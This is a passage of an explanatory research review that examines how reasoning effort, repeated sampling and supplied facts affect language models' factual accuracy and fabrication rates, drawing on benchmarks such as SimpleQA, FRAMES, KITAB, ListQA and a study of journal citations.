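| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 | 58.0 → 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SimpleQA | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, FRAMES | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 | 7.6 → 10.1 |
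| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 27.4 → 45.6 |

With reasoning, GPT-5 doubled its correct answers on SimpleQA and made fewer errors. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 45 to 74 per cent. This is the expected result for a large model that has stored many facts it cannot recall directly. The improvement on FRAMES was larger, partly because GPT-5 declined three quarters of those questions without reasoning.

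Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B in a different way. On 800 SimpleQA questions, the model gave about 377 fewer wrong answers with reasoning and only 4 fewer right ones. The number of right answers did not rise, probably because a model of that size has stored few of the facts. Reasoning mainly led it to decline questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly, which leaves users much better off.

By contrast, with more reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about two more wrong answers on SimpleQA for every additional right one. Claude Sonnet 4 gave three more, but its prompt also changed, because the reasoning version included an instruction to use its whole token allowance.

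### Lengthening the reasoning further

To increase reasoning beyond this first step, Zhao and colleagues used whichever control each model offered. OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have effort settings, while Gemini 2.5 and Claude accept a budget of reasoning tokens. For the Qwen3 models, and for smaller open models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning, up to 12 times.

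Accuracy barely changed when models reasoned more. o4-mini reasoned more than eight times as much, with no clear change in accuracy on any of the three tests. Claude reasoned nearly three times as much and gained under 2 points. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort.

The main exceptions were the two Gemini models, which gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens and then levelled off. A budget of 256 tokens often cut off their reasoning partway. One FRAMES question was who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out only the new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it could finish the calculation, which gave 1968, and it correctly answered Harold Wilson.

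Models often gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's wrong-answer rate rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. With reasoning more than eight times as long, the rate rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B, which gave about 200 more wrong answers in 800 questions. The rate fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was trained to imitate DeepSeek R1.

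A combined score can hide such changes. The researchers also calculated an F-score,

2*c* ÷ (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* of incorrect ones and *n* of abstentions. GPT-5's score on SimpleQA stayed at about 52 per cent while its reasoning grew tenfold. Replacing an abstention with a guess raises this score whenever the guess has a better chance of being right than half the current score, which here is 26 per cent. The score can therefore hold steady while a model swaps abstentions for guesses that are wrong nearly three times in four. Anyone who would rather have no date than a false one loses by that exchange.

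### Willingness to answer

Accuracy barely changed, so most of the change in errors must have come from models answering more or fewer questions. Zhao and colleagues checked this by finding questions that a model got wrong at one reasoning level but not at another, and looking at whether it answered correctly or declined to answer at the other level.

Of the SimpleQA errors that Grok-3 mini avoided by reasoning longer, 93.1 per cent became abstentions and the rest became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8 per cent became abstentions. GPT-OSS-20B moved in the opposite direction, and 95.0 per cent of its new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two tests the share was above 85 per cent.

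These percentages are less striking than they look, because when a model knows very few of the answers, nearly every reply that is not wrong must be an abstention. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 3.5 per cent on SimpleQA in Ma and Hewitt's tests. Among Qwen3-8B's replies with reasoning on, abstentions also made up 95 per cent of those that were not wrong (66.7 of every 70). The nearly flat accuracy is better evidence for the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES is an exception, because 71.5 per cent of the errors it avoided with 512 tokens instead of 256 became correct answers.

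The theory allows more reasoning to make a model attempt either more questions or fewer, but it doesn't explain why models differ. Zhao and colleagues don't settle the cause either, but they found a clue in GPT-OSS-20B's output.

### From "maybe" to "fairly sure"

One SimpleQA question is what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, the artificial intelligence association. The answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B generated 2011, 2012 and 2014 as candidates, favored 2012, expressed uncertainty and answered "I don't know".

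At high effort, the model began with the same uncertainty and suggested 2008. It then falsely stated that AAAI had first named Fellows in 2001, which ruled out the right answer early in its search. After trying a few more years, it wrote that AAAI had recognised Mylopoulos "maybe in 2005".

The model then wrote that it recalled reading a sentence that gave 2005, and that his CV might list the fellowship with that date, but added "I'm not entirely sure". Next it cited the list of Fellows on the AAAI website and stated that the 2005 entry included him, even naming his university as the list would. Soon afterwards it wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that answer. The model had not forgotten the instruction to answer only when sure, since it returned to it several times along the way.

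The model had no CV or website to consult. Each piece of support came from the same weights as the first guess, so 2005 was no more likely to be right at the end than when the model first proposed it. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar on a question about the bond in a 2006 Florida criminal case. With 256 tokens, it ran out of room and abstained. With 512, it claimed in its thought summary that CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all gave a figure of $2 million, although it had no search tool. The reference answer is $3,000.

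In multi-step questions, a wrong premise can carry through more steps. A FRAMES question asks for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. At both low and high effort, GPT-OSS-20B dated *Wonderlands* to 2024 instead of 2022, so it looked for a game from 2014 instead of *Borderlands 2*. At low effort it then got stuck and abstained, but at high effort it picked the 2014 game, invented an alien vessel called "The Ark" as its villain, and cited a Wikipedia article from memory as support.

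Because these examples were selected, the researchers also measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on SimpleQA. On average, it appeared 45.7 per cent of the way through at low effort and 17.2 per cent at high effort. The high-effort reasoning is more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort, although the researchers describe it as appearing earlier. At high effort, the model also wrote far more after the wrong answer first appeared, and repeated that answer more often.

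Repetition seems to raise confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that they were more confident in an answer when their reasoning had mentioned it more often, even if it was wrong. When a model reasoned and answered over several rounds with its earlier replies in view, the probability it gave to repeating itself rose close to certainty after one round, but its accuracy did not improve. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a model would abstain if the invented support were removed from its reasoning, so it is likely but unproved that this support led the models in their cases to answer.

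Such text can also mislead a checker. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weaker models acting as judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they could read the reasoning. In one example, the reasoning placed the Green Day song "21 Guns" on the wrong album, and the rest of the reasoning was consistent with that error.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also found that larger reasoning budgets made reasoning models more overconfident. They asked models how confident experts are in various statements about climate and health. Reasoning models chose the right level 48.7 per cent of the time, while models with a search tool did so 89.3 per cent of the time.

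### Asking many times and taking a vote

Another way to use more computation is to have the model answer a question several times and take the most common answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this on five models with 1, 5, 10 and 15 attempts, and accuracy again changed little. o3-mini was as accurate with one attempt as with 15. The largest gain on SimpleQA was about 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

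But voting reduced wrong answers in all five models, by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. On SimpleQA, 56 to 97 per cent of the errors it removed became abstentions, probably because guesses vary between attempts while abstentions all count as the same answer. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" in 6 of 15 attempts and spreads the other 9 over five different years. No year can come up more than five times, so the abstention wins even though most attempts gave a date.

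Voting therefore helps with facts a model has not stored as long as its wrong guesses differ. If every attempt gives the same wrong year, such as 2005, voting will return that year. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) ran the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning makes wrong answers converge. Agreement between attempts is thus a weaker sign of knowledge in a reasoning model than it appears.

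### A study that found gains

In *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) reported that extra computation raised factual accuracy by 2 to 8 per cent. Differences in method account for most of the apparent contradiction with Zhao and colleagues.

Most of the questions were of the FRAMES kind. One asks who was president in 2012 of the country whose currency was the Unidad de Valor Constante, so the model must first identify Ecuador. Zhang and colleagues used versions of Qwen2.5 that they had trained to imitate the reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. To test the effect of reasoning length, they gave a 32-billion-parameter model 1,000 such questions and either cut its reasoning off at limits from 256 to 8,192 tokens or prolonged it with "Wait". Accuracy rose up to 2,048 tokens and then stopped rising.

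The two models they imitated wrote about 1,350 to 1,450 tokens per question without a limit, so the shorter limits cut off their reasoning. In a published example with a 256-token limit, the model was cut off just after placing the University of the Rockies in Colorado, and it then wrongly answered "United States". The Gemini models showed the same effect, and the plateau beyond 2,048 tokens agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found.

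Some of the gains from repeated attempts come from the scoring. One measure, like pass@*k*, counted a question as correct if any attempt was right. The other was a majority vote that counted ties as correct. With two attempts, any disagreement is a tie, so the question counts as correct if either attempt is right. That rule alone would make two attempts look best, and Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy under the vote peaked at about two attempts and declined with more.

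In a revised version of the paper, retitled *Follow the Path*, they added SimpleQA, which allows a comparison of both kinds of question on the same 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a single attempt, in per cent, was:

| Version of the model | ComplexWebQuestions (several steps) | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original, direct answer | 42.8 | 8.7 |
| Original, told to think step by step | 43.5 | 9.9 |
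| Trained on reasoning text | 47.1 | 9.4 |
| Trained on reasoning text written with supplied facts | 47.7 | 7.8 |

On SimpleQA, training on reasoning text added less than a point, and training on text written with supplied facts lowered accuracy by about a point. Both kinds of training added 4 or 5 points on the questions that combine facts, but that gain is uncertain because the training text came from the same collection of questions, and in the paper's first version all four scores on these questions were between 48.5 and 49.7 per cent.

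Supplying facts brought the clearest improvement. To produce the text for the last row, Zhang and colleagues gave QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 short chains of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, along with each question. R1's answers then matched the reference 72 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent, with half as much reasoning. In the published examples, the chains contain the answer. For example, a question about where the government of Seychelles is located came with the fact that Seychelles is in Africa. The two sets also differ in size, so the chains may not account for the whole 16-point gain.

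Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which ask for obscure items that meet several conditions. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and cut the wrong-answer rate from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the wrong-answer rate by over 10 percentage points.

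### Measurements of effort in 2026

The rise in wrong answers is not universal. Aijaz and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, the larger sibling of GPT-OSS-20B, on about 125,000 of their Arabic questions at three effort settings:

| Effort | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Reasoning tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% | 456 |
| Medium | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% | 1,716 |
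| High | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% | 6,296 |

More effort brought slightly fewer wrong answers here, perhaps because the model declined almost no questions at low effort and so had few abstentions to turn into errors. The change at the final step, to high effort, is also probably overstated, because about a sixth of the facts produced no valid result at that level, where many attempts hit an 8,000-token limit. Across the whole collection, going from medium to high effort raised the share of facts the model knew by 1.5 points in Arabic and lowered it by 0.3 points in English.

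*PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist, so every substantive answer was a fabrication. Reasoning models did worse than models without reasoning, but the two groups also differ in training. GPT-OSS-20B fabricated less at medium reasoning effort than at low. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison showing that a change that improves reasoning also makes a model less factual.

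When a question asks for an estimate of a quantity, the choice of model again matters more than the effort setting. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), the typical error was 16 to 23 per cent for Gemini Pro and Claude Opus and over 78 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku, and more effort did little to close the gap. GPT-5.2 improved from low to medium effort but showed no clear further gain at high. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model returned no usable answer 88.8 per cent of the time because it used all of its 2,000-token allowance on reasoning. The few questions it answered were easier, which made low effort look better than high on one of the study's measures.

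## Lists of books under constraints, from memory and with the facts supplied

Most of the experiments on reasoning effort asked for one answer at a time. A list is harder, because the model must recall several items, check each one against the request and judge when it has run out. KITAB tests this by asking for an author's books that meet given constraints. Some of its prompts also include the author's full list of works, so that the model's ability to check books can be tested separately from its memory.

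### How KITAB works

Abdin and colleagues sampled 20,000 writers at random from Wikidata and dropped those born before 1850 and those with fewer than 10 or more than 300 works. After matching the rest against Open Library, an online catalogue, they had 599 authors, and they added 12 well-known ones as a check on quality. The data include each author's English titles and publication years.

Of the 12,989 queries, 8,239 set one condition on an author's books and 4,750 set two. Among the single-condition queries, 3,043 give a range of publication years, 1,672 give the number of words in the title and 1,080 give its first or last letter. The other 2,444 concern names of people or cities in the title.

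About 660 of the single-condition queries (7.99 per cent) and about 36 of the two-condition queries (0.76 per cent) have no book that satisfies them.

The scoring sorts the titles in an answer into three groups: books the author did not write, books by the author that meet the condition, and books by the author that fail it. The first group mixes fabrications with real books by other people, because telling them apart would require a catalogue of every book ever written. Titles are matched leniently, so a near match to a known title counts as that book, and a title one word too long or too short still passes the word-count condition. The researchers searched the web for the rejected titles in a sample of GPT-4's answers and found that about 5 per cent of the answers contained a title the author had written, so the error rates are slightly too high.

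### GPT-4 with three prompts

The tests date from 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. In one condition it answered from memory. In another, the prompt told it to list all the author's books first and then select the ones that qualified. In the third, the prompt supplied the full list of the author's books with their dates. The results for single-condition queries, in per cent, were:

| | From memory | Own list first | Full list supplied |
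|---|---|---|---|
| Titles not by the author | 26 | 33 | 0 |
| Titles by the author that meet the condition | 51 | 49 | 78 |
| Titles by the author that fail it | 24 | 19 | 21 |
| Completeness | 24 | 26 | 70 |
| Answers with no errors or omissions | 8 | 8 | 31 |

All three prompts included instructions to think step by step and give a one- or two-sentence reason before each title, so this comparison has no version without chain-of-thought. The first two columns compare a short chain-of-thought with a more elaborate one.

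Supplying the list of books removed the false titles and nearly tripled completeness. But a fifth of the titles GPT-4 chose from the list still failed the condition, and it missed three in ten of the titles that met it. Completeness was lower for queries with two conditions, at about 12 per cent from memory and 52 per cent with the list.

### Why listing first added false titles

When GPT-4 made its own list first, it gave almost no extra correct titles and more false ones. The older GPT-3.5 did worse. The share of its titles that were not by the author rose from 20 to 44 per cent, while completeness stayed at 16 per cent.

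Many of the errors arose at the listing stage. A request for all of an author's books goes beyond what the model has stored, and 42 per cent of the titles in GPT-4's own lists were not by the author. Selecting from the list reduced this to 33 per cent, still above the 26 per cent from memory. The selection step checked whether titles met the constraint, such as beginning with V. A title alone doesn't show who wrote the book, so an invented title can pass.

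Some titles seem to have been listed because they met the constraint. One query asked for books beginning with V by Russell Humke Fitzgibbon, who wrote about Latin American politics. The correct answer was *Visual Outline of Latin American History*. GPT-4's list began with "Vatican and the Kremlin" and "Vatican in World Politics", followed by titles about the Catholic Church in Austria, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Fitzgibbon wrote none of them. The first two begin with V, and the rest seem to follow from them, since a model's own output becomes part of the text it continues. Abdin and colleagues noticed this pattern by reading answers and did not count how often it occurred.

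### Years, letters and little-known authors

The effect of each prompt depends heavily on the condition. These are GPT-4's results for six of the eight types, in per cent:

| Condition on the title or book | Not by the author, from memory | Not by the author, own list first | Completeness, from memory | Completeness, full list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in a given period | 21 | 27 | 31 | 88 |
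| Starts with a given letter | 41 | 36 | 29 | 83 |
| Ends with a given letter | 23 | 38 | 15 | 46 |
| Has a given number of words | 21 | 33 | 7 | 39 |
| Contains a city's name | 12 | 46 | 33 | 38 |
| Contains no city's name | 36 | 34 | 31 | 91 |

When the prompt listed books with their publication years, 90 per cent of GPT-4's choices fell in the right period, compared with 46 per cent from memory. With the list, the model could compare each book's year with the requested period instead of having to recall the year.

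When the constraint was the last letter of the title, only 31 per cent of GPT-4's choices met it even with the list supplied, although the titles contain all the information needed. Asked for books by Gabriel García Márquez whose titles end in "a", and given a list that included *Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Fragrance of Guava*, it chose *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*. The model was limited here by computation rather than knowledge, so current reasoning models, which can spell a title out before deciding, should do much better.

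Some high scores can be reached with little checking. On average, 92 per cent of an author's titles contain no city's name, so a model that copied out the whole list would be right about as often as GPT-4, whose choices were right 93 per cent of the time. Listing books first increased the share of false titles most, from 12 to 46 per cent, when the title had to contain a city's name. Few titles qualify, and for some authors the right answer is probably an empty list. A model that has just written out many doubtful titles may be less likely to give that answer.

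Lists for authors with ten or fewer links on their Wikidata pages, a rough measure of fame, contained many more false titles than lists for other authors. Above ten links, the rate of false titles dropped and then stayed flat. The researchers suggest that a model stores an author's books only after the author appears a certain number of times in its training data. Fame had no clear effect on whether the lists were complete or whether the books met the condition.

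### Precision and completeness

Later work reports KITAB results as precision, the share of listed titles that are correct, and completeness, the share of correct titles that are listed. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose a user asks for Toni Morrison's novels from the 1970s, which are *The Bluest Eye* (1970), *Sula* (1973) and *Song of Solomon* (1977). One model lists these three and adds *Tar Baby* (1981) and *Beloved* (1987), so its precision is 60 per cent and its completeness is 100 per cent. A second model starts with the same five titles and removes the two later novels, but also removes *The Bluest Eye* because it is uncertain whether the book came out in 1969. Its precision is 100 per cent and its completeness is 67 per cent.

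The second list contains no errors, but it omits Morrison's first novel, and a reader would have no way of noticing. Someone checking citations would want the shorter list, while someone compiling a bibliography might prefer the longer one and delete the extras.

Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, found a similar trade-off when they ran KITAB's single-condition queries on Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, and on two reasoning models built from it. To make Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft trained Phi-4 on 1.4 million prompts with reasoning and answers written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Phi-4-reasoning-plus then had a short phase of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems, after which it wrote about one and a half times as much. The scores, in per cent, were:

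| | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, from memory | 19.3 | 23.2 | 27.6 | 37.9 | 53.7 |
| Completeness, from memory | 8.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 20.3 |
| Precision, list supplied | 88.5 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 84.7 |
| Completeness, list supplied | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 69.2 |

The reasoning versions became more precise and more complete when the list was supplied. From memory, they became more precise but less complete, and even the best of the three Phi models was wrong about nearly three quarters of the titles it listed.

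Dividing completeness by precision gives the approximate length of a model's lists, and from that the number of right and wrong titles. For every 100 books that should have appeared:

| From memory | Titles listed | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 42 | 8 | 34 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 23 | 6 | 17 |
| o3-mini | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 20 | 18 |

These counts are rough, since the published scores are probably averages over queries of different sizes, but they show that the main change was in length, with Phi-4-reasoning listing half as many titles as Phi-4. Deleting half of Phi-4's titles at random would leave about 4 right and 17 wrong, which is hardly worse than Phi-4-reasoning's 5 and 16. Phi-4-reasoning-plus did somewhat better than random deletion, which would have left about 4 right and 18 wrong for a list of its length.

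GPT-4o and o3-mini, both from OpenAI, show a larger contrast, but they are not a matched pair. They differ in training as well as in reasoning, and o3-mini, the reasoning model, is probably smaller and so likely to have stored fewer books. From memory, GPT-4o was both more precise and more complete, although the Phi results would suggest the opposite for precision. With the list supplied, o3-mini did better on both measures.

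### Filtering or lost knowledge

The Phi results may mean that reasoning filters candidate titles without supplying new ones. The model generates some titles and rejects several, removing more wrong titles than right ones. This would explain why precision rose as completeness fell. It would also explain the gains with the list supplied, since every candidate is then in the prompt and better checking improves both measures.

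Alternatively, the extra training may have displaced some of the facts Phi-4 had learned, because it adjusts the same weights that store the titles of novels. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on science, mathematics, code and safety, and favoured prompts that need several steps of reasoning over those that mainly test factual recall. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting, and the model's score on MMLU Pro rose from 71.5 to 74.3 per cent. But MMLU Pro is multiple-choice and includes many calculations, so a model could improve on it while losing the ability to recall an author's minor works.

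The plus version doesn't fit either explanation neatly. If reasoning only filtered out books, a model that reasons at greater length should list fewer of them, yet completeness rose from 4.9 to 6.3 per cent. Completeness should also have fallen if further training displaced more knowledge, although the reinforcement learning was so brief that it may have displaced almost nothing.

The test settings also differed, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers ran Phi-4 once at temperature 0, where a model nearly always takes the most likely next token. They ran the reasoning versions five times at temperature 0.8, which allows less likely tokens and could change both the length and the accuracy of a list. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues say only that adding reasoning generally seems to improve precision and reduce completeness, and suggest that the models' small size limits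 what they can recall. A better test would compare the same weights with reasoning on and off.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) provides that test on other subjects. Its 9,045 questions come from Wikipedia tables, and each answer is a list of 3 to 10 items. In a published example, a model was asked which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. It named three of the four winners and added *Wonderlus*, which was nominated but did not win, so its precision and completeness were both 75 per cent.

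The main score, F1, combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × completeness ÷ (precision + completeness).

The first Morrison list would score 75 and the second 80, so F1 slightly favours the list with the missing novel. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ran eight models with reasoning off and on, and F1 rose for all of them, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. For some models they also supplied the Wikipedia page that contains the answer:

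| F1 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning off, page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 36.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 18.7 | 80.5 |

Precision and completeness, the two parts of F1, both improved on a separate pair of scores based on matching names in the text. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision rose from 43.7 to 52.3 per cent and its completeness from 37.8 to 43.0. Claude Opus 4.6's precision rose from 45.6 to 50.8 and its completeness from 40.2 to 43.2. Precision rose more for both models, which is consistent with reasoning filtering out some wrong items. But filtering cannot raise completeness, so reasoning must also have brought up correct items that the models had left out, as the experiments on stored facts would predict.

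This makes it less likely that chain-of-thought by itself caused the fall in completeness for Phi-4-reasoning, and more likely that the model's extra training or small size contributed. The instructions also matter. KITAB sets no minimum length, while the ListQA prompt asks for at least three items. Like the ten-entry rule in Niimi's prompt, this pushes a model to fill the list. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini gave fewer than three items in 21.7 per cent of its answers, up from 14.0 without it. The share fell from 29.0 to 11.8 per cent for Gemma 4 31B and from 11.7 to 0.1 for Qwen 3.5 27B. Reasoning thus made some models more willing to give a short list and others more careful to meet the minimum. ListQA gives no credit for admitting that a list is short.

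Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that reasoning helps models organise what they already know and brings diminishing returns where knowledge is missing. They base this partly on reasoning adding more points on simple lists than on lists that also ask for details of each item. That evidence is weak, because scores on the detailed lists start much lower. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 35.2 to 45.0 on simple lists and from 15.1 to 23.4 on detailed ones, so its proportional gain was larger on the detailed lists. The effect of supplying the page supports their conclusion better, since it added 34 to 65 points in the nine models tested, while reasoning never added as many as 10.

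The choice of model also affected scores more than reasoning effort did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 60.7, at its low reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.4 at its high setting and wrote far more text.

### Supplied facts together with reasoning

Neither the Phi tests nor ListQA shows how much of the gain with supplied facts depends on chain-of-thought. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of supplied facts from that of chain-of-thought. Its questions concern complete, bounded sets, such as the 88 constellations that astronomers recognise. A question might require a model to sort the constellations into groups, count each group and compare the totals, without saying that the model needs the whole set. The benchmark has 4,800 such questions, each with 8 to 10 answer options, and the median set has 12 members.

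Asked simply to list the sets from memory, 11 open models had F1 scores between about 5 and 37. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers varied the prompt and averaged accuracy over the models:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 31.9% |
| List the relevant items first | 33.3% |
| Think step by step | 34.1% |
| List the items first and think step by step | 34.4% |
| Full set supplied | 33.9% |
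| Full set supplied and think step by step | 46.8% |

Supplying the set alone raised accuracy by 2 points and chain-of-thought alone raised it by 2.2, but the two together raised it by 14.9. A model needs the complete set to count reliably, and it does not do the counting if it answers at once. The result held when the researchers translated the questions. Across 17 languages, adding chain-of-thought to a supplied set raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points.

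Accuracy rose only 1.4 points when a model listed the items itself, and adding chain-of-thought to that list brought it to just 34.4 per cent. This agrees with KITAB, where GPT-4's own list was a poor substitute for the real one. When models reviewed and revised their answers three times, accuracy fell for all 11. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 44.2 to 39.9 per cent. Zhang, Meng and colleagues suggest that a critique based on the same incomplete knowledge can reinforce the mistake.

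Even with the set supplied and chain-of-thought, the models missed more than half of the questions. Most of these models were small, and stronger ones do better. Gemini 3 Flash reached 65.2 per cent with chain-of-thought and no supplied set. The researchers read 100 of its errors and attributed 42 to missing knowledge, 38 to faulty reasoning and 17 to misunderstanding the question's requirements. More careful reasoning might correct many of the 38 reasoning errors, but correcting the 42 knowledge errors would take facts that the model had not produced.

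## Journal articles only: a request that the best-known papers fail

KITAB's conditions usually leave a model some well-known books to list. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi tested what two models do when a journals-only rule excludes most of the best-known papers.

### The request and the checking

The models had to list ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics, such as diffusion models, federated learning and retrieval-augmented generation, all areas where conference papers dominate. For each article, they had to give the publication details and their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the paper exists exactly as described. They had no search tool.

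GPT-5.2 answered with reasoning effort set to medium and to none. Gemini 3 Flash answered at its high and minimal settings. Users cannot switch off its reasoning completely, so some of the minimal-setting answers may have involved a little reasoning. Each model produced one list per topic at each setting, which gave 250 records per model at each setting.

Twenty undergraduates searched Google Scholar for the titles and recorded the published reference and its citation count, or that they had found nothing. Niimi then checked the results by hand. This second check matters because a computer science paper often appears first as a preprint, then at a conference and later in a journal, so a venue that looks false may be real.

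### Fewer violations, more false journals

Reasoning sharply reduced constraint violations in both models, while distortions and fabrications became more common. The share of records in each class, in per cent, was:

| | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 74.8 | 13.2 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Distortion | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
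| Fabrication | 8.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| None of these | 12.4 | 65.2 | 21.2 | 49.2 |

The last row is not in the paper; it is 100 minus the sum of the three error classes. The figure of 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.2's fabrications without reasoning is a correction. Niimi prints 8.8, but gives the rise to 10.8 as 2.8 points and elsewhere counts 20 such records out of 250, both of which imply 8.0.

In Niimi's tests, the fall in violations and the rise in distortions were statistically significant for both models. The rise in fabrications was significant only for Gemini.

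Without reasoning, most of the model's violations were conference papers, such as the Informer entry. The model had stored the venue and wrote it down, so chain-of-thought reasoning only had to check it against the journals-only rule.

Nearly all the additional distortions were conference papers cited with a false journal. Their number rose from 7 to 23 for GPT-5.2 and from 11 to 25 for Gemini, while preprints with a false journal stayed between 4 and 7 at every setting. Autoformer, for example, is in volume 34 of the NeurIPS proceedings, starting on page 22419, but the model placed it in volume 35, issue 10, pages 1–15 of an IEEE journal.

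Of the 57 fabrications that the two models produced with reasoning, 25 were presented as surveys and 19 named an IEEE journal. The invented review of privacy-preserving knowledge distillation in *IEEE Access* fits both descriptions. Niimi points out that such journals publish on almost any subject, and that adding "a review" to a topic makes a believable title. The paper doesn't give matching counts for the 35 fabrications produced without reasoning, so the pattern may not come from reasoning.

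### Entries that met the request

If the three classes don't overlap and everything outside them is a real journal article, GPT-5.2's lists of ten contained an average of 1.2 journal articles without reasoning and 6.5 with it (bottom row of the table). Gemini's average rose from 2.1 to 4.9. These gains, which Niimi does not report, are much larger than the rise in false entries.

The classes probably don't overlap, because their definitions exclude each other. The rest of the assumption is less secure. Niimi counts only conference papers and preprints as violations, so a book chapter, a thesis or a real article credited to the wrong journal would fall into the remainder. The classes also don't record whether the articles were famous or on the topic.

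The gain may have occurred because reasoning helped the models recall stored articles, as it helped reasoning models recall Wikipedia facts in the experiment by Calderon and colleagues.

With reasoning, false entries (distortions and fabrications) rose from 1.3 to 2.2 in an average GPT-5.2 list, and from 1.3 to 2.5 in an average Gemini list. But suppose a reader strikes out every entry that openly names a conference or a preprint server. Without reasoning, 63 of GPT-5.2's 250 records remain, and 32 of them (51 per cent) are false. With reasoning, 217 remain, and 54 of them (25 per cent) are false. For Gemini, the share falls only from 38 to 34 per cent. These figures assume that every fabricated entry names a journal. With reasoning, a reader who trusts the remaining entries is misled more often per list, but each of those entries is more likely to be real.

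### Scores that ignore the rule

Niimi also scored every record from 0 to 2 for authenticity, without regard to the journals-only rule. The number of records with each score was:

| | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: real paper, accurate details | 140 | 166 | 158 | 123 |
| 1: real paper, some details wrong | 90 | 57 | 77 | 97 |
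| 0: no such paper | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| Average score | 1.48 | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.37 |

Reasoning therefore made GPT-5.2 slightly more accurate and Gemini less accurate. Niimi concludes that the effect on authenticity depends on the model. However, the scale is coarse. It gives full marks to an accurately described conference paper even though the user asked for journal articles, and it deducts no more for a made-up journal than for a wrong page number.

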